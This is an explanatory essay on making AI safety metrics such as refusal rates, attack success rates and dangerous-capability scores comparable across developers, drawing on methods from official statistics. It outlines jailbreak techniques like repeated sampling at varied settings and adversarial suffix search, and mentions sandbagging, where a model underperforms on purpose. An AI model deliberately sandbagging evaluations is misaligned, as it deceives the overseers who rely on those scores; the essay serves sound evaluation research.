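# What official statistics harmonization teaches about making AI safety metrics comparable across developers

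## What makes official statistics comparable, and what AI developers report

Official statistics are the figures that public bodies publish about a country, such as its population, employment and inflation. Each country's statistical office has its own methods, but governments and researchers want to compare the results. Harmonization means making figures from different producers or periods comparable. *Data Harmonization* (Granda and Blasczyk, 2016) applies the word to all efforts to standardize the inputs or outputs of surveys that span several countries or cultures. Harmonization can happen at any stage, from choosing the questions to coding the answers.

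When an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, it usually reports how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often attackers get past its refusals, and how well it performs on tests of dangerous skills. Two developers may use the same name for a metric but count different things. Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, so their methods are a natural place to look for a solution.

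The glossary of SDMX (2018), a technical standard that statistical agencies use to exchange data, defines comparability as the extent to which the difference between two statistics comes from a difference in the true values. Suppose one country's statistical office reports that 30% of households consist of a single person, and a neighboring country's office reports 38%. If the whole 8-point gap comes from how people live, the figures are comparable. If some of it comes from how the two offices define a household, the figures are only partly comparable. The formal conditions for a valid comparison are much stricter than having the same name for both statistics.

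The UK Government Statistical Service's *GSS harmonisation support*, a guidance page for analysts, distinguishes comparability from two terms often confused with it, consistency and coherence. Consistency means using the same definitions and terms across different sources, such as one definition of a household in several datasets. Comparability concerns the method of measurement. For example, Wales and Scotland can compare their wellbeing figures because both use the same measure. Coherence is how well separate outputs fit together, such as figures on income and earnings. Two AI developers could be consistent by defining a successful attack in the same words, yet publish figures that aren't comparable because one allowed the attacker a single try and the other allowed a hundred.

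The Government Statistical Service treats harmonization as a spectrum that doesn't require everything to be identical. Even telling users which sources they cannot compare counts as harmonization. Its examples of mistaken comparisons are comparing surveys with different questions and comparing a figure for the whole UK with one for Wales alone.

### Input and output harmonization

Under input harmonization, every producer follows the same procedure, while under output harmonization, each uses its own procedure to deliver the same defined quantity. Output harmonization is ex-ante when the producers agree on the quantity before they collect data, and ex-post when someone converts figures that different offices have already collected for their own purposes.

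The European Union has tried all of these on one subject, household income. *Harmonising socio-demographic information in household surveys of official statistics* (Körner and Meyer, 2005) describes the experience from inside Germany's Federal Statistical Office. The European Community Household Panel, a survey of living conditions, began with uniform questionnaires and detailed common rules, and Germany ran it that way from 1994 to 1996. From 1997 to 2001 Germany, like Luxembourg and the United Kingdom, instead converted national data into the panel's format. In 1999 the European statistical system decided to replace the panel with a new survey, EU-SILC. EU regulations fix the variables each country must deliver, but national offices have much more freedom in how they obtain them. The Nordic countries take incomes from government registers, while Germany sends out questionnaires and collects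 89 types of income information to deliver 23 target variables.

An example from the same survey shows why an office might want that freedom. The old panel required respondents to state in a matrix how each household member was related to every other. In German trials, people made mistakes, left parts blank or gave up on the interview. For EU-SILC, the German office asks only how each person is related to one reference person, adds a few questions, and calculates the remaining relationships. This gives the same quantity from questions that are easier to answer. Identical procedures therefore do not guarantee equally good measurement.

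Körner and Meyer conclude that agreeing on outputs in advance is the most promising route, at least for this survey, and that complete harmonization is probably only a theoretical option. They write as staff of an office that had to use the common questionnaire, which may have influenced their view. Granda and Blasczyk also provide evidence against converting figures afterwards. They report that the conversions for the household panel took a lot of resources and needed staff who knew both formats in detail, and that those staff often solved problems by deciding ad hoc which variables to recode or merge.

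For AI developers, input harmonization would mean that every company runs the same requests under the same settings and scores the responses the same way. Output harmonization would let each company use its own test, as long as the test estimates an agreed quantity. At present, a reader who wants to compare two published scores usually has to attempt ex-post harmonization.

### Three tools

**Metadata standards.** Metadata are structured information about how a figure was produced. *Metadata*, a glossary entry from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, divides them into structural metadata, which identify the data (titles, units, lists of codes), and reference metadata, which explain how the data were collected and how good they are. A metadata standard is an agreed list of such facts for every producer to supply in the same format; SDMX is the best-known family of these standards. With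 this information, a reader can see that one office counted students at their parents' address and another counted them where they study. But the difference remains, and the reader may be unable to correct for it. Producers can also leave fields vague.

A shared definition fixes what everyone counts. A typical example is the UK Government Statistical Service's *Marital or civil partnership status harmonised standard* (2020), which consists of one question about a person's legal status, nine possible answers, and instructions for adding the answers up. If a respondent on the telephone replies "single", the interviewer has to find out which of the nine answers applies, since someone who says this may be divorced or widowed. The precision matters because the same people can fall into different categories depending on what is being measured. Two divorced people who live together as a couple are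 divorced in law, but they count as cohabiting under the Government Statistical Service's *Cohabitation harmonised standard*. A table of legal status and a table of living arrangements therefore measure different things, and a careless heading can hide that.

Writing down a definition does not ensure that people adopt or understand it. When the Government Statistical Service reviewed the marital status standard, it found that the earlier version was not widely used, and that some people thought the question was about their relationship and answered that they were cohabiting. The European Social Survey's *The measurement of legal marital and relationship status in the ESS* reports that the organizers of a large academic survey encountered the same confusion.

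National offices may also follow the same guidance but define a term differently. *Counting the Population or Describing Society* (Coast, Fanghanel and colleagues, 2016) traces the definition of "household" through fifty years of censuses in England and Wales and in France, both of which draw on United Nations guidance. By 2011, the census in England and Wales required members of a household to share cooking facilities and a living room, sitting room or dining area. Since 1954, the French census has defined a household as everyone who lives in one dwelling. Four strangers who rent rooms in a flat and share only the kitchen are therefore four households in London and one in Paris. Coast and colleagues judge that households in the two censuses are not really comparable.

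**Concordance tables.** A concordance table, also called a correspondence table, maps the categories of one classification to those of another. It is useful when two producers have good reasons to keep different categories, or when one producer replaces an old set with a new one. Eurostat's *Correspondence table* warns that a one-to-one link is not always possible. The UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note on the ISIC, Rev. 4* (2024) describes a table that links every class in the fourth revision of the international classification of economic activities (ISIC) to one or more classes in the fifth, and vice versa.

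When an old category splits in two, a user who has only the old total needs weights as well as a table matching old categories to new ones. Suppose a category called "publishing" covers 1,000 firms and the new classification separates books from software. The table can show that the old category feeds both new ones, but knowing that 700 firms go to books and 300 to software requires evidence about the actual firms. Eurostat reserves the term "bridge coding" for this kind of numerical mapping. Statisticians can obtain the numbers by classifying the same cases under both the old and new rules, which yields a comparability ratio.

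Some conversions work in only one direction. Germany's national classification of occupations sorts jobs by title, whereas the international one sorts them by the level and type of skill. As Körner and Meyer explain, statisticians can convert German codes into international codes with some loss of information, but cannot do the reverse. The loss was acceptable for EU-SILC because the survey needed only broad occupational groups. A concordance cannot restore detail that nobody recorded, and this limit will matter for AI test results whenever a developer has published a percentage but withheld the individual responses.

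Granda and Blasczyk observe that statistics on births and marriages are fairly easy to harmonize across countries, while divorce is harder because laws and customs differ, and migration may allow only the most basic harmonization or none. AI safety metrics look more like divorce than births, because someone has to define a refusal or a successful attack before anyone can count it.

### What AI developers report

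Developers publish their test results in model reports, which many companies call system cards or model cards. Nearly every safety figure in these reports depends on a judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a refusal, a success or a correct answer. The judge may be a human expert, another AI model or a simple program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that", and different judges can disagree about the same response.

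The *refusal rate* is the share of a set of requests that a model declines, and its meaning depends on what is in the set. Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests, such as requests for help with building a bomb, and the model declines 190 of them. The refusal rate is 95%, and a high rate is good. The tester then sends 200 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and the model declines 10. The refusal rate on this set is 5%, and a higher one would mean that the model turns away more people with ordinary questions. If the tester pooled the two sets, the refusal rate would be 50%, about the same as for a model that refused half of all requests at random.

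The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which a judge rates a jailbreak attempt as successful. A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, written to get around a model's refusals. If an attacker gets one attempt at each of 100 harmful goals and succeeds on 8, the ASR is 8%. If the attacker gets 20 attempts at each, and a goal counts as reached when any attempt works, the same model might have an ASR of 35%. The ASR also depends on how the judge defines success. For example, some responses agree to help but then give instructions that would never work, and a judge could count these as successes or failures.

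A *dangerous-capability score* is a model's result on a test of skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as virology or hacking. A model that solves 15 of 50 hacking exercises scores 30%. A high score is a sign of danger, but it only measures what the model can do. Developers need a separate test to establish whether the model would do it for a stranger who asked.

Such a score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and settings that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. With a program for running code and ten tries at each exercise, the model in the example might solve 25 instead of 15. The glossary of the EU's code of practice for advanced AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, describes elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances what a model shows, so that testers can measure the full range it can probably attain.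 A low score can therefore mean that the model is harmless, that the testers did too little to draw out its abilities, or that the model held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and must test the model with tools like those it will have in normal use. These requirements address the quality of testing but fall short of input harmonization, because two companies could satisfy them with different tools and different numbers of attempts.

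### Who compares the numbers

Different groups compare these figures for different purposes. A hospital that wants a model to answer patients' questions will care how often it refuses harmless medical requests, and may choose a supplier partly on that number. Rival developers can use one another's results to check whether their own safeguards lag behind, or to advertise that they do not. Campaigners compare companies to inform the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation practices of eight developers, five American and three Chinese, with the requirements of the EU code. It covers methods rather than scores, much as a statistician would examine reference metadata before looking at any figures.

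The most formal use of comparisons between models is in regulation. Under the code, a developer normally has to let independent outside evaluators test a new model, but may skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed as acceptable. Samwald and colleagues attach three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Third, there must be no known difference between the two models that gives reason to expect a material increase in risk. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error.

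So whether outsiders examine a model at all can depend partly on comparability. The developer needs deep knowledge of the reference model. The code presumes this knowledge for the developer's own models but otherwise requires access to such things as the model's parameters. Rivals seldom share those, so the reference will usually be an earlier model from the same company. This avoids the problem of comparing two companies' methods, but one company's methods can also change over time, causing what statisticians call a break in series. If the company tested its older model with more attempts or better tools, the newer one may score lower for that reason alone.

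The two fields differ most in who does the measuring. Statistical offices are public bodies that measure others, such as households, firms and patients. They also answer to a professional code, the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2014 (UN Statistics Division, 2023). AI developers measure their own products, and a bad result can drive away customers or delay a release. Outside testing is the obvious way to offset this conflict of interest, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares how much of it the same eight companies allow before release.

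Some of the bodies that help produce official statistics can have an interest in the results. Britain's Office for National Statistics does not report to any minister, but its French counterpart, INSEE, is a directorate of the economics ministry. Coast and colleagues note that French census counts affect each municipality's budget, and that municipalities maintain the register of dwellings from which the census takers work. Still, INSEE, rather than the municipalities, organizes the census and defines a household, whereas an AI developer generally chooses the test, the elicitation and the judge, and then publishes the score.

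## Theory: when two safety scores can be compared

Suppose one AI model has an attack success rate of 65% and another has 40%. The higher rate alone does not establish that the first model is easier to break. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which that conclusion would follow. The paper, whose authors all work at Microsoft, draws on inferential statistics and on measurement theory, which social scientists use for things that nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is.

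Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) often contain a mistake that would be obvious in a medical trial. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat the two percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population. If the 65% were survival after two years and the 40% survival after three, nobody would accept the comparison, however many patients had taken part.

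### What an attack success rate estimates

An estimand is the exact quantity a researcher wants a reported number to estimate. In the trial, it is the three-year survival rate among everyone who might receive the treatment. For an ASR, it is the probability that an attack achieves a harmful goal. This probability has no definite value until someone specifies the success criteria, the distribution of harmful goals and the attack conditions.

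The success criteria determine which responses count as undesirable, including whether useless instructions count. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and in what proportions, which matters because a model may resist requests for malware better than requests for propaganda. The attack conditions describe what the attacker can use, such as access to the model's internals. A tester also needs a rule for combining the results of several attempts at a goal into one verdict.

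In practice, a judge stands in for the success criteria, and a finite list of prompts stands in for the distribution of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires the two estimands to be comparable, so that a difference between them would bear on the claim about safety. Measurement validity requires each ASR to measure its own estimand accurately. *European statistics Potential to further improve quality*, an EU report, similarly defines comparability in terms of differences in statistical concepts and in measurement tools and procedures.

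Running the same procedure on two models is neither necessary nor sufficient for their scores to be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where testers need one definition but different tests in English and French. Conversely, if test questions have leaked into the training data of a model's newer version, running the same test on both versions no longer measures the same thing. In the terms of official statistics, the first case is output harmonization, which can work if the estimand is fixed, and the second is input harmonization, which can fail even when everyone follows the rules.

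### How many attempts count

An ASR counts goals rather than attacks, and testers often treat a goal as achieved if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a prompt works 1% of the time, the probability that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

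The number 392 comes from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. Their method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. They generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per prompt. A scoring program then picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. The other method, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. Huang and colleagues ran that search for 500 steps but generated only one response, using the final string. They reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

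Chouldechova and colleagues object that the first figure is close to a best-of-392 rate, while the second is a single-try rate. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from different steps of its search. We cannot tell from the published figures which method would then do better.

To measure the effect of the settings, they drew 49 responses per prompt at each one. On the larger Llama 2 chat model, the single-try ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest, most random temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made some prompts less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and a prompt with a small chance per try will often succeed at least once in 49. On the smaller chat model, the single-try rate also rose with temperature.

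Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the baseline from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. The original baseline sent each harmful prompt unaltered and took one response. The rerun took 50 responses at a high temperature, and the ASR on the smaller chat model reached 0.83 without any jailbreak. The best method in the original study had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 has little meaning. The models are also old, and the results show a measurement problem rather than how safe current models are.

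Some researchers use the opposite rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds, because it focuses on reliable attacks. Under this rule, more attempts lower the ASR. The table below shows how much the ASR can differ between rules for a single invented model. The attack has a 50% chance of success per attempt on 10 of 100 harmful goals, a 1% chance on 40, and no chance on the other 50.

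| Rule for counting a goal as achieved | Expected ASR |
|---|---|
| The only attempt succeeds | 5.4% |
| At least one of 50 attempts succeeds | 25.8% |
| At least one of 392 attempts succeeds | 49.2% |
| All of five attempts succeed | 0.3% |

These are hard to tell apart by name. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a goal that at least one of several attacks achieves. The paper introducing the GPTFuzzer jailbreak uses the same term for the ASR of the single best attack across all goals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their ASRs ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation.

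The single-try ASR does not contain enough information to build a table for converting between ASRs measured with different numbers of tries. Suppose attacks on model A have a 20% chance of success per try for every goal, while attacks on model B always succeed for 20% of goals and never for the rest. Both models have a single-try ASR of 20%, but after 50 tries per goal, A's ASR is almost 100% and B's is still 20%.

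A conversion therefore needs to know how the chances vary between goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, here called a and b. For a large number n of harmful attempts at each goal, the ASR is then approximately

1 − C · n^(−a), where C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)

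and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. If a is 0.5, four times as many attempts halve the share of goals that remain unachieved, so an ASR of 80% at 100 attempts becomes about 90% at 400. This could serve as a concordance between two companies' tests, provided that the beta distribution fits and that someone can estimate a and b. Estimating them takes results for individual prompts, which a single published percentage does not supply.

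### When the judge makes mistakes

Even if two developers agree on the number of attempts, their judges can be wrong. Let α be the true attack success probability in a test with one attempt per goal. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it labels a real success as a success. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it labels a failed attack as a success.

An attack can enter the count in two ways. With probability α it really succeeds, and the judge then recognizes it with probability TPR. With probability 1 − α it fails, and the judge wrongly counts it with probability FPR. Adding the two gives the expected ASR, written E(ASR), which is the average over many repetitions of the test:

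E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally vulnerable, each with a true rate of 0.5. The judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes. The figures imply that on A it catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures:

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46.

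On B it is more ready to call something a success. It catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

If a developer reports only a judge's overall accuracy, readers can't tell whether the judge makes more mistakes on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which the creators of a jailbreak noticed that both of their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful response, which rarely happened with other models. Attacks can also cause mistakes, since a string of gibberish may confuse a model into producing nonsense that some judges count as a success. Human audits of newer models have found such differences in judge errors too.

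False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for online content moderation. If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a model with a true ASR of 1% will have an expected measured ASR of about 5.9%. If its developer cuts the true ASR tenfold, to 0.1%, the expected measured ASR drops only to 5.1%. Nearly all of that 5.1% comes from false positives, and a rival whose judge has a slightly lower FPR could report 3% for a model that is much less robust to attacks.

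A judge that misses most successes lowers the measured success rate. If it never raises a false alarm but catches only a fifth of real successes, a true rate of 10% appears as 2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check AI agents handling transactions, includes a case in which the judge reported no defects at all. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

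Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's false positives. Suppose that a model never complies with a harmful request, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently each time. In a best-of-392 test, the judge will flag at least one response to about 98% of the prompts, making a perfectly safe model look almost defenseless. Prompts that really succeed 1% of the time would give the same result. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evidence of this effect when people checked responses that an automatic judge had flagged. On one small model, the attack with the highest reported ASR used very many attempts, and its ASR was the lowest of those compared after the researchers adjusted for false positives. People did not check the responses that the judge had rated safe, so the adjustment leaves out successes that the judge missed.

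### Correcting for the judge

The judge-error formula can be turned around to recover the true rate. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α,

and solving for α gives

α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. In the two-system example, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for B, which removes the false difference.

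The correction requires both the ASR and a calibration set, which is a sample of responses that someone labels by hand to compare with the judge's labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates the TPR as the share of human-labeled successes that the judge also labeled successes, and the FPR as the share of human-labeled failures that the judge labeled successes. The sample must contain enough successes and failures to estimate both rates. If the true ASR is 1%, a random sample of 1,000 responses will have only about ten successes from which to estimate the TPR. The method also treats the human labels as correct, although people disagree about what counts as harmful.

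*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that the TPR must exceed the FPR, meaning the judge does better than chance. A judge that barely meets this condition is of little use, because the correction divides by TPR − FPR. An error of one percentage point in the ASR becomes an error of about 1.7 points in the corrected rate when TPR − FPR is 0.6, and 10 points when it is 0.1.

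In the example above, measuring the judge's errors once and using the result for every model would save money on labels but make the comparison worse. Averaged over the two systems, the judge has a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. Correcting with these averages gives rates of about 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, which widens the gap between two equally vulnerable systems from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure with real models. On biology questions with known answers, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. An AI judge from Mistral was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave almost a tie, about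 5 points off the true gap, with an uncertainty interval from −64 to +53 points. A different method, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true figure.

These were knowledge questions rather than attacks, and the judge was unusually poor, with a TPR − FPR of only 0.09 for Gemma. Still, the result rules out one form of harmonization, in which a central body certifies a judge once and publishes a single correction for all developers. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on each model first and sharing the error rates only if they prove stable. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise ask testers to report the judge's performance separately for each model and, where appropriate, each attack.

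### Harmful prompts that were harmless

Even with a perfect judge, a safety test is flawed if its prompts do not represent harmful goals. Researchers call this a failure of content validity, meaning that a test's items do not match what it claims to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Even without a jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with 80% or more in a few categories. These rates may overstate how unsafe the models were, because many of the prompts were innocuous. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites charge their subscribers.

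Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks were most successful in the category of political activities, with an ASR above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten prompts in this category with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly would not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. Several prompts asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign materials, without giving it enough detail to do so. The classification is Chouldechova and colleagues' own reading of the policy, and a stricter reader might count some borderline prompts as harmful.

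Harmless prompts also distort comparisons. Suppose that 30 of the 100 prompts on a list are harmless. A model that refuses all 70 harmful requests and answers the rest has an ASR of 30%. A second model refuses everything that mentions sex or politics, including 25 of the harmless prompts, but complies with 10 harmful requests. Its ASR is 15%, so it looks twice as safe. The same problem affects the rerun in which plain prompts reached 0.83, because Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 160 prompts. That figure still shows the effect of repeated attempts, but some of the responses counted as successes were presumably answers to ordinary questions.

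The same reasoning casts doubt on claims that a model is weaker in one risk area than another. If the prompts about adult content are easy to answer safely and the prompts about hate speech are borderline, the difference between the two attack success rates may reflect only the difficulty of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if the prompts follow the distribution of harmful requests that real users send. The comparison then supports a narrower claim, about how often the model misbehaves in normal use rather than how vulnerable it is.

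### Refusal rates and dangerous-capability scores

Chouldechova and colleagues expect their argument to apply to other evaluations of AI systems. Refusal rates show how easily conceptual coherence can fail. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models 141 requests about protein design and sorted the responses into five classes, from full compliance to direct refusal. The same responses give a refusal rate of 30.2% if direct and indirect refusals count, 31.5% if empty and off-topic responses are added, and 47.3% if partial help with caveats is also included. The paper's definition of its headline rate varies too, since its methods section counts direct refusals and non-responses but not indirect refusals.

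It can also be ambiguous whether the model or a filter is refusing. On a separate set of requests that any model should decline, every refusal recorded for Anthropic's models came from a content filter in the company's service. Those refusals should count for a customer who wants to know how the service will behave, but not for a researcher who wants to know what the model would do without the filter.

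Refusal judges can also fail on validity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard, a program that classifies responses, with the majority view of three human annotators, and they agreed on 89.5% of responses. The annotators were divided on responses that asked for clarification, or that mentioned a limitation and then gave some help, but WildGuard labeled these as refusals. A model that often asks clarifying questions would therefore receive a higher refusal rate than one that answers at once, even if both were equally willing to help.

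Dangerous-capability scores have an equivalent definition problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that testers both call accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the two may be nearly the same, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because it also depends on which questions the test's creators happened to choose. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

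Suppose one model reliably solves 30 of 50 hacking exercises and another reliably solves 24. The first is certainly better at these 50. But if the exercises are treated as a sample of all similar ones, each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the 12-point gap might vanish with another set of 50. A regulator who wants to know what a model could do to real computer networks needs an estimate that extends beyond the exercises tested, whereas a company's report may support only a claim about the benchmark.

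Refusals can make a capability score invalid. Weidener and colleagues describe a study by Cai and colleagues in which three of six leading models refused every task on a test of protein design with specialized software. If a tester recorded those refusals as wrong answers, the three models would score zero, even though the same models without safeguards might do very well. Comparing them with a more compliant model would confuse refusal with inability. Leaked test questions cause the opposite error, because a model can score highly by remembering the answers.

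### Comparisons that survive imperfect conditions

Few published scores meet both conditions in full, but some conclusions need less. Suppose that the judge is imperfect but has the same TPR and FPR on two models, A and B. Subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

E(ASR_A) − E(ASR_B) = (TPR − FPR)·(α_A − α_B).

The contribution of false positives cancels out. As long as the judge does better than chance, the models' expected ASRs are in the right order, but the gap between them is smaller than the true gap.

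Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, observed something close to this in a pilot study. They tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more unsafe responses when the harmful part of a request was in another language. Replacing one judge with another raised the overall rate of unsafe responses from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the effect of translation fell only from 11.5 points to 9.9. This comparison was within one model, where a judge's errors are most likely to stay constant. They are less likely to stay constant across developers, whose models write in different styles.

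A large enough gap can show which system is more vulnerable even when the judge's error rates differ between systems. In the example of the two equally vulnerable systems, the judge's inconsistency creates a false gap of 14 points. If the reported gap were 30 points, the system with the higher ASR would be more vulnerable, whichever system the judge treated more harshly. Anyone who can put limits on the judge's error rates can make this calculation without knowing them exactly. However, the calculation doesn't account for different numbers of attempts, which is why even the large gap between 0.89 and 0.31 left the better method unknown.

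Two scores with different estimands can sometimes still be ranked, because the mismatch can only bias the comparison in one direction. If a developer allows 100 attempts per goal and reports an ASR of 10%, the rate for a single attempt cannot be higher than 10%. A rival with 30% on a single attempt therefore has the more vulnerable model, provided that the prompts and the attack are the same and the judges are reliable.

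Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while an AI judge gave Haiku 64% and Sonnet 36%. Rankings are especially unreliable when models are nearly tied. Fiedler compared two models whose accuracy on mathematics questions differed by only 0.3 points, and the judge's raw verdicts showed a statistically significant gap of about 4 points in favor of the less accurate model. This is a problem for the EU code's exemption from outside testing, because whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" can depend on small differences.

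Many red teams, the testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, don't need comparable scores because they are looking for examples of bad behavior that nobody has anticipated. One confirmed set of working instructions for a weapon proves that the model can produce them, however many attempts it took and however an automatic judge scored the other responses. People can check the response themselves, and the developer can start on a fix. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this work from their argument. Their conditions apply once someone turns the examples into a rate and compares it with another.

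## Audits of developers' model reports

Whether two safety scores are comparable depends on details such as the number of attempts, the judge's mistakes and the choice of prompts. Readers can check these details only if developers publish them. Some researchers therefore audit model reports by going through each one with a checklist and recording what it contains.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI present their results

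Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relies on refusal rates alone. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate on harmful requests and an over-refusal rate on benign ones. OpenAI trains its models to help as far as they safely can, an approach it calls safe completions and introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. This person could be preparing for a holiday or building explosives.

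A safe or harmless response does not have to be a refusal. If a model answers the firework question with general advice but leaves out the figures, a judge who counts refusals may record none, while a judge who looks for harmful content will record a safe response. A model could therefore have a harmless response rate of 98% and a much lower refusal rate on the same requests.

The table below shows some of the headline results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. One comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and another from OpenAI's account of how it developed GPT-6 Astra. The last two come from Bao's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (2026), a Chinese news article about OpenAI's system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

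| Developer | Metric and model | What counts | Out of | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmless response rate, Claude Opus 5 | Harmless responses | Single-turn harmful requests | High |
| Anthropic | Over-refusal rate, Claude Opus 5 | Refusals | Benign requests | Among the lowest of any recent model |
| Anthropic | Safeguard trigger rate, Claude Fable 5 | Sessions in which safeguards trigger | All sessions | Under 5% on average |
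| OpenAI | Refusal of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra | Refused requests | OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests | 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI, according to Bao | Safe refusal score, GPT-6 Sol | Safe refusals | Prompts about severe biological and chemical threats | 0.980, against 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI, according to Bao | Multi-turn jailbreak defense, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Successful defenses | Attacks at each budget tested | Higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget |

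None of these headlines identifies the judge, and only the last mentions how much effort the attacker could put in. Readers have to look for these details in the body of each card.

Most of the results are relative to other models, usually the company's previous one. OpenAI's figures for cyber jailbreaks suggest that GPT-6 Astra refuses far more of these requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, if both models faced the same prompts and the same judge. The figures don't show whether Claude would refuse 70% or 99% of the same requests, so a customer can't use them to compare the two companies' models.

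Even comparisons between one company's models can go wrong. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from those published at launch. A time series built from each model's own card may therefore differ slightly from one built from the comparisons in the newest card. OpenAI has also replaced its older standard evaluations as its main measure because they had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to register further progress. The new measure, Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that represent challenging examples from real use. A statistical office would mark such a change as a break in series.

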